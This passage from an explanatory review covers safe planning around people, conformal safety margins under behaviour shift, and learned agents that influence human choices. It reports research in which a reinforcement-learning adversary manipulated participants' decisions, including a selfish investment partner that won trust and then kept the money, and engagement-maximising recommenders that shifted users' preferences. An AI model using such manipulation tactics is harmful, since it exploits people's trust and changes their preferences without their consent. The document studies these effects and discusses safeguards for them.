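| Predictions ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was clearly faster. Its collision rate was slightly higher, but with 1,000 trials per method, the difference could be due to chance. The rate was about the same (1.8%) with a person who never changed objects, a type absent from the training data. It rose to 3.8% with a person who always went for the robot's apparent target.

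The last result shows that SLIDE's safety guarantee depends on the learned model. It holds only if the person's actions stay within the predicted limits, and this person sometimes did the opposite of what the network had learned. SLIDE also solves the game approximately, by reinforcement learning, because an exact solution is impractical with 39 numbers in the state. This may be why even the robot that planned for an unrestricted opponent had some collisions. Pandya and colleagues suggest verifying the approximate solution afterwards and switching to the more cautious policy when predictions are wrong. They have not tested SLIDE with people.

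### When a policy changes the behaviour it predicts

*Conformal prediction* puts a safety margin around each prediction. For example, a designer records 99 people crossing in front of a car and, for each one, measures the largest gap between the predicted and actual path. The 90th smallest of these gaps becomes the margin. The next person has at least a 90% chance of staying within this margin of their predicted path, however poor the predictor is. The only condition is that the new crossing is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that it could equally well have appeared anywhere among them.

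A car that uses the margin breaks this condition. It keeps farther away or accelerates at different moments than the car that collected the data, and pedestrians respond to the difference. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an *endogenous distribution shift*. They calculate a margin, drive with it, record how others respond and then calculate a new one. They prove that this process converges if changing the margin has only a small effect on behaviour, and that change in behaviour has only a small effect on the next margin. In simulations with two or three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. But each new margin is valid for the behaviour that the previous policy produced, so the guarantee fully applies only once the process has converged.

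Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for every update along the way. They start with a margin $r$ that is wide enough to be safe, record how people respond and calculate the margin $q$ that would have been enough. The next margin $r'$ must also allow for the change in behaviour that the new policy will cause:

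$$r'\;\ge\;q+\kappa\,|r'-r|.$$

The number $\kappa$ is the most that people's paths can shift, in metres, for each metre of change in the margin. If $r$ is 2 metres, $q$ is 0.8 metres and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the smallest safe margin is 1.2 metres. Going from 2 to 1.2 changes the margin by 0.8 metres, so people's paths can shift by up to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 metres, and adding this to $q$ gives 1.2. The car can't cut its margin straight to 0.8 metres, because people may behave differently once it drives closer to them.

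In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, this method kept the pedestrian within the margin in at least 90% of runs, as intended, while the margin shrank and settled at about 0.78. When the researchers recalculated the margin without the extra allowance, the share of runs within it fell almost to zero at first and recovered only once the margin stopped changing. The share also fell almost to zero when they fixed the margin in advance.

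Leaving the margin does not always lead to a collision, since this pedestrian moved away from the car. In a second simulation, with small drones, no method had a collision, probably because the other drones had learned to keep clear. The margin settled in the drone test, which used $\kappa=0.6$, but the proof that it settles requires $\kappa$ below 1/3 and so does not cover this case.

Applying this to people requires an assumption about how strongly they respond, expressed as $\kappa$. Someone who waits when a car is two seconds away but steps out when it is 2.1 seconds away changes their path abruptly, and no small $\kappa$ describes that. The pedestrian simulation also used 1,000 independent runs for each policy, but repeated runs with a real person would not be independent, because the person remembers earlier encounters. *When Environments Shift* (2026) develops robust conformal planning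 for a wider set of shifts, including changes in traffic density, visibility, social norms and how agents affect one another. Margins like these can show that a car keeps its distance from people, but they do not measure whether those people start to drive or walk differently when the car is absent.

### Steering choices with a learned model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, deliberately used a learned model to manipulate people. They worked in three steps:

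1. They fitted a recurrent network to the recorded choices of people doing a task under ordinary conditions.
2. They trained an "adversary" by reinforcement learning to steer this network towards a chosen goal.
3. They tested the trained adversary on new people.

| Task | People whose choices trained the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the adversary's target, against 50% for equal choice |
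| Press a key for one symbol but not another | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | The selfish adversary earned more, and the fair one narrowed the gap in earnings |

In the first task, the adversary assigned rewards to the squares before each choice, but it had to give each square exactly 25. It usually put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If someone tended to switch back to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they switched.

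This is strong evidence that a learned model can steer choices, but weaker evidence of harm. Each square had the same number of rewards, so a person who always chose the target earned as much as someone who always chose the other. The second task is clearer evidence of harm, because people were trying to avoid errors. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and received no information about the person, yet it increased errors by 23%.

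In the investment task, people received 20 units in each of 10 rounds and chose how much to invest. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return to the person and how much to keep. The selfish adversary returned a lot at first to win people's trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the first task against Q-learning, a standard textbook rule. When they tested it on the network that had learned from people, it drew 58% of choices to the target, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on that network. A more flexible model can therefore both improve predictions and make manipulation more effective.

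The drop from 76% in simulation to 70% with people may be partly due to differences between the two groups of people. The adversary may also have created situations that the recordings did not cover. Conservative Q-learning could reduce errors in those situations, but would not rule out manipulation.

### Estimating changes in preferences before deployment

A system can also learn to steer people as a side effect, without the instructions the adversary had. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders that choose which items to show people. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a recommender built to maximise long-term engagement can increase it by moving people towards those tastes.

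The method trains a network on past recommendations and choices. At each step, the network estimates a person's preferences $u_t$, and an assumed formula converts these into probabilities of choosing each item. The designer can then simulate how preferences would change under a recommender before deploying it.

The designer also has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define good preferences. They propose two reference points: the preferences that people started with, $u_0$, and those that they would develop if they saw random items, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. Let $x_t$ be the item that the person chooses. The new recommender is trained to maximise the expected sum of

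$$u_t^\top x_t+\nu_1\,u_0^\top x_t+\nu_2\,(u_t^{\text{rnd}})^\top x_t,$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. The first term is how much the person values the item now. The other two are how much they would have valued it with their original preferences and with those formed by random items. The recommender therefore gains less from teaching people to like something they would otherwise have disliked.

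The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes, so the recommender could do better by shifting users toward those tastes. They weighted all three terms equally.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences after random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
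| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with the two added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement scored best when judged by users' current preferences and worst on the other two measures. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less, so a short planning horizon does not prevent influence.

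These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When the researchers trained them on the learned model instead, the recommender with the two added terms still had a higher estimated total than the one without them. Its estimate was 15.15, close to the true total of 15.52. The estimate for the recommender without the terms was 7.17, more than twice the true total of 3.36. That recommender changed people most, and the model probably overestimated its total because it moved users farthest from the recorded behaviour. This suggests that a designer should be most sceptical of a favourable estimate when the policy has a strong incentive to influence people.

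Carroll and colleagues had to use simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. With real people, the estimates would depend on the assumed choice formula, although a moderately wrong formula did little damage in their tests. The reference points are also debatable, because random recommendations are not neutral and judging people against their original tastes would count most education as harmful. They accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

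### Who chooses the goal, and who can consent

Some influence is useful. The robot arm that exaggerated its own bias helped people notice and correct for it. Dezfouli and colleagues' fair adversary used the same method as the selfish one but was rewarded for equal earnings. It returned more, and people invested more as the rounds went on. Avoiding all influence is also impossible, since drivers will adapt to any car they meet often. Sagheb and colleagues cite evidence that people already have new expectations about how closely they can follow autonomous cars and hold those cars more responsible for avoiding accidents.

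The choice of reward therefore matters more than whether the agent influences people. The designer or owner usually chooses the reward, which may not suit the people affected. A tutoring company might reward its program for time spent studying because that is easy to measure, while students want to pass an exam without studying longer than necessary. One safeguard would be to let the people affected decide which changes are unacceptable, then test for those changes when the agent is absent.

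Consent is easiest to get when the person affected is also the user. A student can choose a tutor, ask what it is meant to teach and stop using it, but the driver behind an autonomous car did not buy that car and may not know that its actions are meant to influence them. Public rules would have to partly replace consent here, as they do with speed limits and road signs.

Even a willing user may find it hard to consent to a particular tactic. Dezfouli and colleagues' participants agreed to a consent form before each task, but the adversary influenced them partly by giving out rewards where they would not notice them. Telling people where the rewards were would probably have ended the effect. A teaching robot, however, could tell people that it is exaggerating its bias and probably still teach them. One useful test is whether the influence would still work if people knew about it. The test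 is imperfect because people may reasonably agree in advance to a surprise, such as an unannounced safety drill.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve is not enough if the agent has changed what they approve of. For example, a recommender may reshape someone's tastes and leave them sincerely happy with the result. Carroll and colleagues partly address this by considering people's original preferences, but a student who has come to love mathematics may rightly feel that their earlier self should not have a veto.
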